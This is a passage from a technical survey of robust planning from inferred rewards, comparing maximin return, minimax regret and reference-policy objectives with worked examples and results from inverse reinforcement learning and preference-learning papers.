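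The other experiment also fixes part of the reward. A cart balances a pole and receives a reward of 1 for every step it survives, but the planner does not know the rewards for two marked stretches of track. One expert acts with only the blue stretch present, where the reward is -2 per step, and tends to keep to the right. Given this expert alone, the maximin policy stays in a narrow range and avoids both stretches. A second expert acts with only the yellow stretch present, where the reward is 2 per step. Given both experts, the maximin policy moves further right, onto the yellow stretch. The demonstrations can influence the policy here because the planner already knows the reward for survival, which a poor policy would lose.

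*Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) later used a similar grid world. A demonstration covering only part of the grid shows some preference for white squares over red ones and for leaving the grid. The method uses a probability distribution over rewards, and λ sets the balance between return and risk. With λ = 1, the method plans for the average reward and takes a shortcut through red squares. With small λ, the version based on regret avoids them.

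### The defence from ignorance

One could defend the tie as the correct answer. The demonstrations do not rule out an indifferent expert, and if the expert is indifferent, no policy is better than any other. On this view, worst-case planning correctly shows that no policy guarantees a higher return than any other.

The defence is right that no policy in the tea example can guarantee a return above −10 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. But a choice can be well supported even when its return cannot be guaranteed. Every compatible reward values tea at least as highly as coffee, so always drinking tea is at least as good as always drinking coffee under all of them, and better under many. Maximin still treats the two policies as equal.

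The same holds for any expert in the demonstration environment. By definition, the expert's policy is optimal under every reward in the feasible set, but maximin ranks it equal to the worst available policy.

Ignorance would explain why maximin ties coffee with water, since the tea drinker's demonstrations don't show which is better. But maximin also ties tea with coffee, even though no compatible reward ranks coffee above tea. The planner therefore cannot tell from a tie whether the evidence is missing or the objective has discarded it.

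The tie would also be the same if the expert had always chosen coffee, or if there were no demonstrations at all.

A useful measure of ignorance should respond to evidence. Lazzati and Metelli propose one called uninformativeness, which is the smallest worst-case loss that any choice can achieve given the feedback so far. In one illustration, a learner uses six pieces of feedback to estimate how much Alice prefers one policy to another. The best estimate is 0.2, with an error of at most 0.82, and the true value is 0.39. The learner knows this error bound, which is large but can be reduced by further feedback. In the tea example, by contrast, the maximin return stays at −10 no matter how many mornings the planner watches.

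Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, also find that unlimited data is often compatible with several rewards. The tie arises because these include constant rewards. Having several rewards would not cause a tie by itself, since the same policy may still be better under all of them.

Knowing that the expert is not indifferent does not help either. Suppose we know that the tea drinker strictly prefers tea to coffee. This excludes the constant rewards, but coffee can still have a reward of −1 and tea a reward of −1 + δ, for any small positive δ. With γ = 0.9, always drinking tea returns −10 + 10δ and always drinking coffee returns −10. Since δ can be as small as we like, neither policy can guarantee any return above −10, so maximin still cannot choose between them.

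A planner could break ties by preferring a policy that is at least as good as another under every compatible reward and better under some. This rule gives the right answer for tea and coffee. In the demonstration environment, it selects the expert's policy or another that is equally good under every compatible reward. But in a new environment, compatible rewards often rank policies differently. Suppose one policy earns 100 more than another under one compatible reward and 1 less under a second. The rule ranks neither policy above the other, even though the possible gain is 100 times the possible loss. To account for the sizes of such gains and losses, the planner must compare policies under each reward before looking for the worst case.

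## Minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising return

The regret of a policy is what it loses by not being the best policy for the reward in question:

Regret(π, r) = max_{π'} J_r(π') − J_r(π)

Both returns are measured in the target environment. The planner chooses the policy whose largest regret over the feasible set is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret.

If a reward in the feasible set is trivial in the target environment, every policy earns the same return under it and so has zero regret. A policy's worst case is its largest regret under any reward in the set, and regret is never negative, so the trivial reward can set the worst case only for a policy that has zero regret under all the other rewards too. The constant reward of −1, which gave every policy in the tea example a worst-case return of −10, therefore no longer affects the choice of policy.

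The free offset disappears for the same reason. *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) proves that the chosen policy does not change if we subtract from all returns a number that depends on the reward but not on the policy. The number appears in both terms of the regret and cancels.

Near-trivial rewards are also harmless, because a policy's regret cannot exceed the reward's spread. Multiplying a reward by α multiplies every regret by α, so a scaled-down copy of a reward gives a smaller regret than the original. Scaled-down copies were enough to cause a tie under maximin return. The problem for minimax regret is scaled-up copies, because the feasible set still does not fix the reward's scale.

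In the tea example, with rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, always drinking tea has zero regret under every compatible reward. Always drinking coffee has a regret of 20 if tea is worth 1 and coffee −1, so the planner chooses tea. If the target environment offers only coffee and water, always choosing either one could have a regret of 20. Tossing a coin each morning has a regret of at most 10, and no policy has a lower worst-case regret. Minimax regret therefore uses the evidence in the demonstrations to choose tea over coffee, and randomises between coffee and water because the demonstrations contain no evidence about which is better.

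Trivial rewards also cause problems for best-case planning. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli describe "best-case" methods as choosing the policy with the smallest regret under the most favourable compatible reward. The zero reward gives every policy zero regret, so every policy meets this criterion. In practice, the result depends on which reward the method happens to pick.

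### The two routes again

In the example from Huang and colleagues, the top route earns 100 under w₁ and 70 under w₂, and the bottom route earns 90 under both.

| Policy | Regret under w₁ | Regret under w₂ | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top route | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Bottom route | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Top route with probability 1/3 | 20/3 | 20/3 | 20/3 |

Of the two pure routes, the bottom one has the lower worst-case regret, but a mixture can do better. If the agent takes the top route with probability p, its expected regret is 10(1 − p) under w₁ and 20p under w₂. Both equal 20/3, or about 6.7, at p = 1/3. Any other p increases the regret under either w₁ or w₂, so this mixture minimises worst-case regret.

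Adding the zero reward, a reward that pays 60 on both routes, or shrunken copies of w₁ and w₂ changes nothing in the table.

Minimax regret limits how far the policy falls short of the best one, rather than guaranteeing a minimum return. The mixture earns 93.3 on average under w₁ but only 83.3 under w₂, which is less than the 90 that the bottom route earns for certain. If every available policy is terrible under the true reward, the best of them has zero regret but is still terrible.

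The choice also depends on options that the planner does not take. Suppose a third route earns 120 under w₁ and nothing under w₂. The best return under w₁ rises to 120, so the worst regrets become 20 for the top route, 30 for the bottom route and 90 for the new one. The planner, which previously took the bottom route most of the time, now always takes the top route, and no mixture does better. One defence is that the third route changes how much there is to lose under w₁. But this is a serious objection for anyone who thinks a comparison between two routes should depend only on those two routes. Maximin return does not have this feature, since the bottom route's worst-case return stays at 90.

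### Where the expert acted, the answer is to copy

A reward is compatible if the expert is optimal under it in the demonstration environment, so an exactly optimal expert has zero regret there under every compatible reward. Regret cannot be negative, so copying the expert minimises worst-case regret in that environment.

If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, imitating it is also the only way to minimise worst-case regret. The feasible set contains a reward that gives 0 for the expert's actions and −1 for all others. A policy has zero regret under this reward only if it takes the expert's action in every state the expert visits. The planner therefore does no better by inferring rewards than by imitating the expert.

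When we allow for imperfect experts, the mixture of routes above has a lower worst regret than the expert's top route only because the scale of w₁ and w₂ is fixed. Huang and colleagues allow the expert a shortfall of 25. The expert is optimal under w₁, so w₁ stays consistent when we multiply it by any positive number, and the regret of the bottom route grows with that number. We can multiply w₂ by at most 1.25, which raises the expert's shortfall to 25. Once the set includes these larger rewards, the top route has a worst regret of 25 and every policy that sometimes takes the bottom route has an infinite one, so the planner copies the expert again.

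Minimax regret adds something only when the setting changes. Lazzati and Metelli allow new dynamics, new start states, a new discount factor, and a constraint that keeps the policy's expected discounted cost within a budget. Regret is then measured against the best return among permitted policies, so if the planner cannot serve tea, the lack of tea does not add to its regret.

### Infinite regret after a change of environment

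If the expert is exactly optimal, we can scale up any compatible reward without limit and it stays compatible. A policy's worst-case regret over the whole feasible set is therefore either zero or infinite. It is zero only if the policy is optimal in the target environment under every compatible reward. If no such policy exists, every policy has infinite worst-case regret, and the objective again gives no guidance for choosing between them.

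A ban on tea is enough to cause this, because compatible rewards can put coffee as far above or below water as we like.

In an appendix, Lazzati and Metelli construct an example in which the dynamics change and there are no constraints. An agent starts in state s₀ and has three actions. In the demonstration environment, all three actions move it out of s₀ permanently, and the expert chooses a₁. In the target environment, a₁ leaves the agent in s₀, while the other two still move it out.

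Let r₁ be zero in s₀ and k > 0 in every other state. In the demonstration environment, every policy gets zero at the first step and k at each step after that, for a return of γk/(1−γ). So r₁ is trivial there and compatible with any expert behaviour. In the target environment, a policy that always takes a₁ never leaves s₀ and has a return of zero, while a policy that leaves at once still gets γk/(1−γ). With γ = 0.9, the regret of repeating the expert's action is 9k.

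The planner might therefore choose to leave. Let r₂ give a reward of k for a₁ in s₀ and for any action in the state to which a₁ led in the demonstration environment, and zero otherwise. The expert received k at every step, the most that r₂ gives, so r₂ is compatible too. In the target environment, always taking a₁ yields k/(1−γ), or 10k, under r₂, while a policy that takes a₂ or a₃ at the first step yields zero. Policies that choose at random between staying and leaving also have regret proportional to k under r₂. Since k can be arbitrarily large, every policy has infinite worst-case regret.

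Only r₁ is trivial in the demonstration environment, because r₂ favours the expert's action. But the trivial rewards can do all the damage alone. If r₁ is trivial there, so is −r₁, and for any policy π and reward r

Regret(π, r) + Regret(π, −r) = D(r)

where D(r) is the spread of r in the target environment. The reason is that the regret under r is the distance from π's return up to the highest return, and the regret under −r is the distance down to the lowest. At least one of the two is D(r)/2 or more. So if a reward is trivial where the expert acted but has a spread of D where the new policy will act, no policy can have a worst-case regret below D/2. Scaling the reward up makes this bound as large as we like.

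Keeping every entry between −1 and 1, as Lazzati and Metelli do, makes the regrets finite, though they add that choosing this bounded set over another introduces a bias that is hard to assess. The lower bound still applies. In their example, k can be at most 1 and the spread of r₁ is 9, so every policy has a worst-case regret of at least 4.5. In the savings scheme with free enrolment, dividing the rewards by ten brings them within the limits and leaves a spread of about 4.7, so every saver risks a regret of at least 2.4. More demonstrations in the original environment cannot reduce these figures, because the rewards that produce them are compatible with any behaviour there.

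### Choosing the loss to fit the purpose

In their paper on partial identifiability, Lazzati and Metelli treat minimax regret as one case of a more general rule. They describe a reward-learning problem by what the learner knows about the true reward and what the learner wants to do with it.

The knowledge takes the form of feedback, which is any statement that confines the true reward to some set. Examples are "this expert is within t of optimal" and "this run is no better than that one". The feasible set is the intersection of the sets from all the feedback. The purpose, which the paper calls an application, consists of a set of possible choices and a loss for each choice under each reward.

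| Purpose | What the learner chooses | Loss if r is the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Planning in a target environment | A policy | Its regret under r |
| Imitating a given policy | A policy | The absolute difference between the two returns |
| Judging how much someone prefers one policy to another | A number | The absolute error in the difference between the two returns |
| Recovering the reward | A reward | Its distance from r |

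The learner minimises the worst-case loss, so the uninformativeness of the feedback depends on what the learner uses it for. The same demonstrations can have zero uninformativeness for imitation but high uninformativeness for planning in a different environment.

The framework replaces a stricter test from Skalse and colleagues, who ask whether all compatible rewards lead to the same choice. Suppose an agent chooses once among three actions. One compatible reward gives them values of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives 0.9, 1 and 0. The strict test fails because the best action differs between the two rewards, yet the first action is never more than 0.1 worse than the best. The minimax mixture takes the first action with probability 10/11 and the second otherwise, and loses at most 1/11, or about 0.09. Lazzati and Metelli mistakenly suggest that mixing the two equally would improve on the first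 action alone, but that loses 0.5 under the first reward.

*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) similarly changes the standard for games in which one player responds to another. A learned reward only has to produce approximately the same responses as the true reward, and doesn't have to match it exactly.

### Rob-ReL and the strength of a preference

Lazzati and Metelli also give an algorithm, Rob-ReL, which estimates how much someone prefers policy π₁ to policy π₂, measured by the difference J_r(π₁) − J_r(π₂) under the true reward. It is not a planning algorithm. The feedback it uses may include demonstrations by near-optimal experts and comparisons of single runs or of policies.

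Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of this difference over the feasible set. If the learner answers x, the worst error is the distance from x to the farther end of the range. The best answer is therefore the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst error is half the width, (M − m)/2. Rob-ReL first estimates the policies' occupancies from recordings and explores the demonstration environments to learn their dynamics. It then searches for the rewards that give m and M, alternating between small changes to the reward and small changes to the penalties for violating the feedback.

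With probability at least 1 − δ, the answer's error exceeds the uninformativeness by at most ε, and the algorithm's estimate of the uninformativeness is within ε of the true value. The required data and computing time grow only polynomially with the numbers of states, actions and steps. The bound on the number of recordings is proportional to 1/ε², so halving ε quadruples it.

The guarantee assumes that some reward satisfies all the feedback with slack. No reward can do this if the expert is assumed to be exactly optimal, because the expert's shortfall from the optimal return is never below zero. The guarantee therefore covers demonstrations only if they are allowed a positive shortfall.

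The illustration with Alice comes from a simulated three-lane road. Some positions hold a ball, a square or a triangle, which Alice values at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Over five steps, one policy always steers right and the other always steers left. The feedback consists of one demonstration, two policy comparisons and three run comparisons. After 1,200 iterations, Rob-ReL estimated the range as −0.62 to 1.02, which gives the midpoint of 0.2 and the maximum error of 0.82. A learner who picked an arbitrary compatible reward could have been wrong by 1.64, twice as much.

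This demonstration was deliberately small, and the algorithm received the exact policies and dynamics, so it did not test the guarantees for limited data. The range also includes zero, so the six pieces of feedback do not determine which policy Alice prefers.

For this kind of feedback, the range always includes zero. The zero reward satisfies all the feedback, since it makes every expert optimal and every comparison a tie, and it gives the two policies equal returns. If Alice says she likes π₁ at least as much as π₂, then m is exactly zero, so a trivial reward determines one end of the range and half of the answer. Trivial rewards stop influencing the answer when the loss is regret, but they can still influence it under other losses.

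### Why the planning version is hard to compute

For two fixed policies, the difference in return is linear in the reward, and the feedback defines a convex set of rewards (a set that contains the line segment between any two of its members). Minimising or maximising a linear function over such a set is a standard problem that can be solved efficiently. The inner step of maximin return is also a problem of this type.

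Regret compares a fixed policy with the best policy for each reward, and the best policy changes as the reward changes. For a given π, regret is the maximum of many linear functions of r, one for each competing policy, so it is a convex function of r. Minimax regret requires finding the highest value of this function over the set of rewards, which is harder than finding the lowest. Going downhill on a convex function always leads to the lowest value, but going uphill can lead to a peak that is lower than another peak elsewhere, and a bounded set of rewards may have an enormous number of corners where peaks can lie. Lazzati and Metelli therefore call the problem generally hard.

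One could instead take each competing policy in turn, find the reward that favours it most over π, and keep the largest gap. Each of these problems is linear and easy to solve, but there is one for each competing policy. With four actions, the number of policies that take a single fixed action in each state is about a million for ten states and about 10⁶⁰ for a hundred.

The outer step is not the obstacle, because it minimises a convex function. For any one reward, regret is linear in the occupancy of the chosen policy, so worst-case regret is convex in the occupancy. Zhou and Li prove a similar convexity result. But convexity helps little here, because a planner who cannot find the worst reward for a policy cannot compute that policy's worst-case regret.

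### Minimax regret with learned rewards

Zhou and Li apply minimax regret anyway, using neural networks and an approximate search. They worry that the reward that best fits the demonstrations may not reflect the task. They define a task by its set of acceptable policies, and call a reward aligned with the task if every acceptable policy has a higher return than every unacceptable one. The learner does not know which of its candidate rewards are aligned.

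The candidates are the rewards that come close enough to explaining the demonstrations. In the simplest version, the expert's return under a candidate reward must be within a chosen tolerance of the best possible return. Trivial rewards always qualify because every policy does equally well under them. An earlier definition in the paper excludes them by admitting a reward only if at most k policies do at least as well as the expert. That definition is also unaffected by the scale of the reward, but it requires counting policies, which is impossible when there are infinitely many, so the paper uses the tolerance instead.

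If some policy has a regret below g under every candidate reward, and every unacceptable policy has a regret of at least g under some aligned candidate, then the policy with the smallest worst-case regret must be acceptable. Zhou and Li give conditions under which this holds and expect them to be easiest to meet in tasks that either succeed or fail, such as reaching a goal while avoiding hazards. A learner cannot check the conditions, because they depend on the unknown set of acceptable policies.

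One of Zhou and Li's proofs assumes that no policy has the same return under every reward in the set. This is different from excluding trivial rewards, which give every policy the same return. The assumption also doesn't restrict the choice of policy. If we measure each return relative to the expert's, the expert scores zero under every reward, which violates the assumption. But by their result about offsets, the minimax-regret policy stays the same.

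The method, called PAGAR, trains two policies and a reward together. An "antagonist" policy learns to do as well as possible under the current reward and stands in for the best policy. A "protagonist", the policy the learner will eventually use, trains on the same reward and also learns from the antagonist's runs. The algorithm then changes the reward to widen the gap between the two policies' returns, with a penalty for leaving the candidate set, and repeats. This search is not guaranteed to find the worst reward.

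In the experiments closest to the transfer problem, an agent crosses a small grid of obstacles and sees only the squares near it. Zhou and Li collected ten demonstrations in one layout and trained policies in three others, two with more obstacles and one divided into four rooms. PAGAR outperformed three imitation methods, GAIL, VAIL and IQ-Learn. It also needed less experience to learn than GAIL and VAIL when the layout type stayed the same. With only one demonstration, it needed less experience than VAIL.

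They also added PAGAR to RECOIL, a method that learns from recordings alone, and tested it on simulated robots. The scores below are averages over four runs.

| Simulated robot | RECOIL | RECOIL with PAGAR |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 106.87 ± 2.69 | 111.16 ± 0.51 |
| Half-cheetah | 80.84 ± 17.62 | 92.94 ± 0.10 |
| Walker | 108.40 ± 0.04 | 108.40 ± 0.12 |
| Ant | 113.34 ± 2.78 | 121 ± 5.86 |

The gains are uneven and come from only four runs, which is a particular concern for the half-cheetah, where the baseline's scores varied widely. These robots also acted in the same environment as the demonstrations, where exactly minimising worst-case regret would just mean copying the expert if the expert were optimal. Any improvement there must come from limited data, imperfect training or the tolerance, so it is little evidence about planning under new dynamics. The grid experiments do involve new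 layouts, but their baselines are imitation methods that do not plan for a worst case. These experiments show that the whole procedure works better than those methods, but not how much of the advantage comes from minimising regret.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes a feasible-set approach to suboptimal experts and cites Lazzati and Metelli's work on centroids. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes what its subtitle calls a "coupled minimax approach" and cites earlier minimax methods for evaluating policies from recorded data.

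## Measuring return against a reference policy

A planner can avoid the heavy computation of minimax regret by comparing every policy with one fixed reference policy, π_ref, such as the expert's policy or the policy already in use. The objective is then

maximise over π the value of min_{r ∈ R} [ J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref) ]

with both returns taken in the target environment. For a given π, the bracket is linear in the reward, so finding the worst reward is as easy as it is for maximin return.

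If a reward adds the same amount to every policy's return, that amount cancels in the bracket, as it does in regret, so this objective also removes the free offset. For example, under a constant reward in a task that never ends, every policy gains nothing over the reference.

### If the zero reward stays in the set

Suppose that the feasible set contains the zero reward and that the planner could use the reference policy itself. Choosing π_ref makes the bracket zero under every reward, so the best worst case is at least 0. Under the zero reward, the bracket is zero for every policy, so no worst case can be above 0. The value of the objective is therefore exactly 0, and the policies that achieve it are those with

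J_r(π) ≥ J_r(π_ref) for every r in R

Any other reward that is trivial in the target environment has the same effect.

This objective gives more guidance than maximin return. In the tea example with rewards between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9, and a daily coin toss as the reference, always drinking coffee can return 10 less than the coin toss, so the planner rejects it. Always drinking tea is never worse than the coin toss, so the planner accepts it. But the planner also accepts drinking tea three mornings out of four, and the coin toss itself. All three have a worst-case gain of 0, so the objective can't rank them, even though always drinking tea is the best of the three under every feasible reward that differs between tea and coffee.

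Removing the trivial rewards does not help, because the remaining rewards can be scaled down, which still brings the worst-case gain of every improvement towards zero. If the expert is exactly optimal and rewards are unbounded, scaling rewards up makes any loss unlimited, as it does with regret. Every policy then has a worst case of either 0 or minus infinity.

The reference policy also has to be available in the target environment. If the reference policy is to always drink tea and the target environment offers only coffee and water, then a reward of 1 for tea and −1 for the other two puts every policy's return 20 below the reference's. That is the largest gap the reward bounds allow, so all policies tie again.

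### An expert who chooses at random, but not evenly

Constant rewards are trivial, and they also supply the free offset, so it's easy to take the two defects for one. A different model of the expert separates them. In their paper on reward centroids, Lazzati and Metelli consider a soft-optimal expert, also known as the maximum causal entropy model. This expert maximises the expected discounted sum of

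r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s)

where λ is a known positive number. The second term is a bonus for unpredictability, so the expert tries every action sometimes and better actions more often. More precisely, π_E(a|s) is proportional to exp(Q(s,a)/λ), where Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a and then continuing as the expert does, including later bonuses. An action whose value is higher by 0.69λ is twice as likely.

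To find the compatible rewards, let V(s) be the expert's total value from state s, bonuses included. For a soft-optimal expert, V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ), so taking logarithms of the choice probabilities gives λ log π_E(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Since Q(s,a) is r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state,

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_{s'} p(s'|s,a) V(s') + λ log π_E(a|s)

Any V gives a compatible reward. This is the earlier formula with λ log π_E in place of the advantage A. An exactly optimal expert left A partly free, but here the demonstrations determine it. The scale is no longer free either, because doubling the reward would make the expert more decisive. (If λ is unknown, the scale is free again.)

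Under the zero reward only the bonus matters, so the expert chooses uniformly at random. The same is true of every reward that is trivial in the demonstration environment, since reward shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total. If the expert favours any action at all, the feasible set therefore contains no trivial reward. Yet the return of a policy there is

J_r(π) = V(s₀) + (λ/(1−γ)) Σ_{s,a} d_π(s,a) log π_E(a|s)

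and V(s₀) can be any number, so the worst-case return is minus infinity for every policy. The offset alone is enough to make maximin vacuous. Here, unlike with an exactly optimal expert, bounding the rewards would break the tie, because the lowest V(s₀) that the bounds allow is the same for every policy.

Subtracting the reference policy's return cancels V(s₀) and leaves only quantities the planner knows. The difference in return between two policies is therefore the same under every compatible reward, including the true one, so the planner ranks policies correctly whichever reference it uses.

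Suppose a soft-optimal drinker with λ = 1 takes tea on 80 per cent of mornings and coffee on the rest. The reward for tea must exceed the reward for coffee by log 4, or about 1.39. With γ = 0.9, always drinking tea returns 6.9 more than choosing by coin toss, and always drinking coffee returns 6.9 less. Always drinking tea also returns about 2.8 more than the drinker's own habit, because the planner's objective leaves out the entropy bonus that leads the drinker to sometimes choose coffee.

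This repair works only under the dynamics in which the expert acted. Under new dynamics, V again creates a bonus or penalty for each action whose consequences have changed, and V is still unconstrained. In the savings scheme with free enrolment, that action is staying out, and its bonus depends on V(in) − V(out), which can be any number, positive or negative. The return of a policy that stays out more or less than the reference can therefore be lower than the reference's by any amount. If the reference saver joins at once, the planner must also join at once, even though enrolment is now free. The same restriction applies when the expert is exactly optimal, because if a reward was trivial in the original scheme, so was its negative.

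### The expert as the reference

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, measure the learner's return against the expert's. An earlier algorithm by Abbeel and Ng matched the expert's behaviour, which guarantees a return close to the expert's even when the expert is poor. Syed and Schapire wanted a learner that could outperform a poor expert.

They describe each state by k features between −1 and 1. The reward is w·φ(s), where the weights w are never negative and add up to one. The designer must therefore know in advance whether each feature is good or bad, but not how much it matters. With Ψ(π) again listing the expected discounted total of each feature, the objective is

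v* = max over π of min over w of [ w·Ψ(π) − w·Ψ(π_E) ]

This is a game in which the learner chooses a policy and the environment chooses the worst weights for that policy. Syed and Schapire don't assume that the expert is optimal and don't use the demonstrations to rule out any weights, so the set of weights is not a feasible set. The demonstrations affect the game only through the reference policy.

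Since the weights form an average, the worst choice puts all the weight on the feature where the learner gains least over the expert. The planner therefore maximises its smallest gain on any feature. The value v* is at least zero because copying the expert gives a gain of zero, and it is positive if some policy has higher totals than the expert on every feature.

Their algorithm, called MWAL, begins with equal weights. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights and then reduces the weights, most of all on features where that policy does best relative to the expert. The final policy picks one of the policies from the T rounds at random and follows it. With enough rounds and recordings,

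J(final policy) ≥ J(π_E) + v* − ε

holds under the true reward with probability at least 1−δ. For three features, γ = 0.9, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the theorem asks for about 4,450 rounds and 7,370 recordings, leaving aside other sources of error. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

The algorithm was tested in a driving simulator with three lanes and random traffic. The first feature was ½ if the car touched no other car and 0 otherwise, the second was ½ on the road and 0 on the grass, and the third was ½, ¾ or 1 depending on speed.

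| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, after the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, after the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm reproduced the figures of both experts.

The bad expert tried to hit cars and leave the road, so a careful driver at medium speed does better than the expert on all three features, and v* is positive. A careful but slow driver would not do better on speed, so going faster scores higher on the objective.

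The fast expert already drives at top speed, which no policy can beat, so v* is exactly zero. Every driver who keeps that speed and has no more collisions than the expert ties with the expert. MWAL was guaranteed only to do almost as well as the expert. The drop in collisions must have come from how the algorithm searches, since it puts some weight on collisions during the search.

Without an expert, MWAL maximises the worst-case return itself. Syed and Schapire call its medium-speed policy the best for the worst-case reward. With these features, a slow, careful driver does just as well, because both policies have a worst-case return of ½ per step, which they get when all the weight is on collisions. Using the bad expert as a reference would distinguish the two policies.

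If the designer is unsure whether a feature is good or bad, Syed and Schapire recommend including both the feature and its negative. Equal weights on the two give a reward of zero everywhere, so v* is zero by the earlier argument. Every gain on a feature is also a loss on its negative, so the learner can do no better than match the expert's totals. Syed and Schapire point out that MWAL then mimics the expert, as Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does.

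### Where to put the zero

The offset also arises in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), which addresses a different problem. A designer writes a reward that works well in the training environment but may leave something out. The robot treats this reward, called the proxy, as evidence about the true one. A candidate true reward becomes more probable if it gives a high score to the behaviour that the proxy produces in training, compared with the behaviour that other proxies would have produced. The robot samples candidates from the resulting distribution and plans for the worst of them.

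The reward for a trajectory ξ (a complete run) is w·φ(ξ), so shifting all features by the same vector φ₀ adds w·φ₀ to the reward of every trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that such a shift in the training environment does not change the inferred probabilities. A shift also doesn't change which trajectory is best under any one w. But w·φ₀ differs between candidate values of w, so the shift can change which candidate gives a trajectory its lowest reward, and therefore which trajectory a cautious planner chooses.

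The paper's appendix illustrates this with two actions. If we shift the features so that the second action's features are all zero, the robot takes the second action unless the first is better under every candidate reward. The numbers below show this for two candidates, w_A and w_B.

| Zero point | First action under w_A, w_B | Second action under w_A, w_B | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 10, 5 | 2, 6 | First |
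| Second action set to zero | 8, −1 | 0, 0 | Second |
| First action set to zero | 0, 0 | −8, 1 | First |

Within each column, the gap between the two actions stays the same. Setting an action's return to zero is the same as using that action as the reference, and here the reference has the better worst case both times.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that rewards need a reference point, and they compare three:

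- The initial state. The robot tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the rewards.
- The average features of the proxy's behaviour in training. The robot tends to repeat what it would have done there.
- The logarithm of the total of exp(w·φ(ξ)) over all trajectories. This is a smoothed version of the highest reward available under w, so the comparison resembles regret.

The second did best in a preliminary test. They attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps, which usually let the robot find a route like those it took in training. They expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

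In the same test, choosing the worst candidate separately at each step, instead of once for the whole trajectory, had a larger effect. This is more cautious because the combined result can be worse than under any single candidate reward. It also worked better with a limited sample, because different candidates can penalise different types of terrain, so no single candidate has to penalise them all.

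The main experiment takes place in Lavaland, a grid of dirt and grass with a target. The training maps are 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps also contain 5 per cent lava. In the simplest version, the robot has an indicator for lava but can't learn its weight from the training map. In another version, lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to a second. In the hardest version, the robot sees only 50 numbers per square, with no indicator for any terrain, and the designer has forgotten that lava exists.

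Hadfield-Menell and colleagues counted how many runs touched lava. The cautious robot touched it in fewer runs than one that took the proxy literally. All methods did much worse when the designer had based the proxy on a terrain classifier, which could mistake lava for the target. The comparison tests the whole method, including the inferred distribution, so it does not isolate the benefit of the reference. They acknowledge the drawback that the robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold for the same reason it avoids lava.

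The planner in *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design*, a follow-up by Liampas (2023), doesn't use a reference. It uses either the lowest sampled reward in each state or the average reward minus a multiple of the variance. Shifting the features can change both quantities, so where the features' zero is set still affects how cautious the robot is.

### Learning from comparisons

People can also provide evidence about rewards by comparing two options. The standard Bradley–Terry model says that a person prefers trajectory τ₁ to τ₂ with probability

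σ( R(τ₁) − R(τ₂) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and R(τ) is the total reward of τ. Only the difference appears, so adding the same number to both totals changes nothing, and no amount of data can reveal that number. The rest resembles the soft-optimal expert. Doubling the rewards would make the answers more consistent, so the data can fix the scale. The zero reward predicts an even split, so enough one-sided answers rule it out. With few answers, it may remain plausible.

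Measuring against a reference removes this offset only if the offset is the same for every policy. *PARENTING* (Frye and Feige, 2019) gives an example where it isn't. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for an irreversible side effect, so a safe route has a return of 1 and a shorter, harmful route has a return of 0. Subtracting 1 per step changes these returns to −6 and −5, which ranks the harmful route higher. Comparisons of equally long clips can't detect this change. Measuring both routes against a third would not restore the original order, because the offset depends on each route's length.

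In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf et al. (2024) study a learner that has previously recorded data and can ask people to compare trajectories. They credit Zhu et al. (2023) and Zhan et al. (2023) with showing the value of pessimism in this setting. Pace et al.'s objective maximises the worst-case return over the rewards and dynamics that fit the data nearly as well as the best-fitting ones, without subtracting the return of a reference policy.

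They do, however, require every trajectory's total reward to lie between 0 and some maximum, and this assumption can serve as a reference. If the class of rewards lets us subtract a constant from the totals, we can lower each candidate until its worst trajectory has a total of 0, without changing how well it fits the comparisons. A policy's return under each candidate then measures how far the policy is above that candidate's worst trajectory, and its worst-case return is the smallest of these distances. The bound rules out negative returns, so every policy has a worst-case return of 0 if the zero reward is still plausible.

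Pace and colleagues train several reward models, average them, and subtract a penalty where the models disagree. This penalty needs the models to share a zero point. Suppose one model gives tea 1 and coffee 0, and another gives tea 0.2 and coffee 0. The averages are 0.6 and 0, and subtracting the largest disagreement on each drink leaves −0.2 and 0, so the learner chooses coffee although both models score tea higher. If we add 0.8 to every score in the second model, the disagreement moves from tea to coffee, and the learner chooses tea.

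Language models provide a case with an explicit reference. In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024), Fisch, Zayats and colleagues consider a model that has to write a response y to a prompt x, and a set S of plausible reward models. People compare responses to the same prompt, so the offset can be different for every prompt. The objective is

maximise over π the value of min_{r ∈ S} E_x[ E_π r(x,y) − E_ref r(x,y) − β KL(π, π_ref) ]

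where E_π and E_ref are averages over the responses of π and π_ref. The last term is a penalty for moving away from the reference, which is usually the model before this stage of training. KL measures how much the two sets of response probabilities differ, and it is zero only if they are the same. Fisch and colleagues note that subtracting the reference's reward cancels constant differences between reward models and that another baseline policy would also do.

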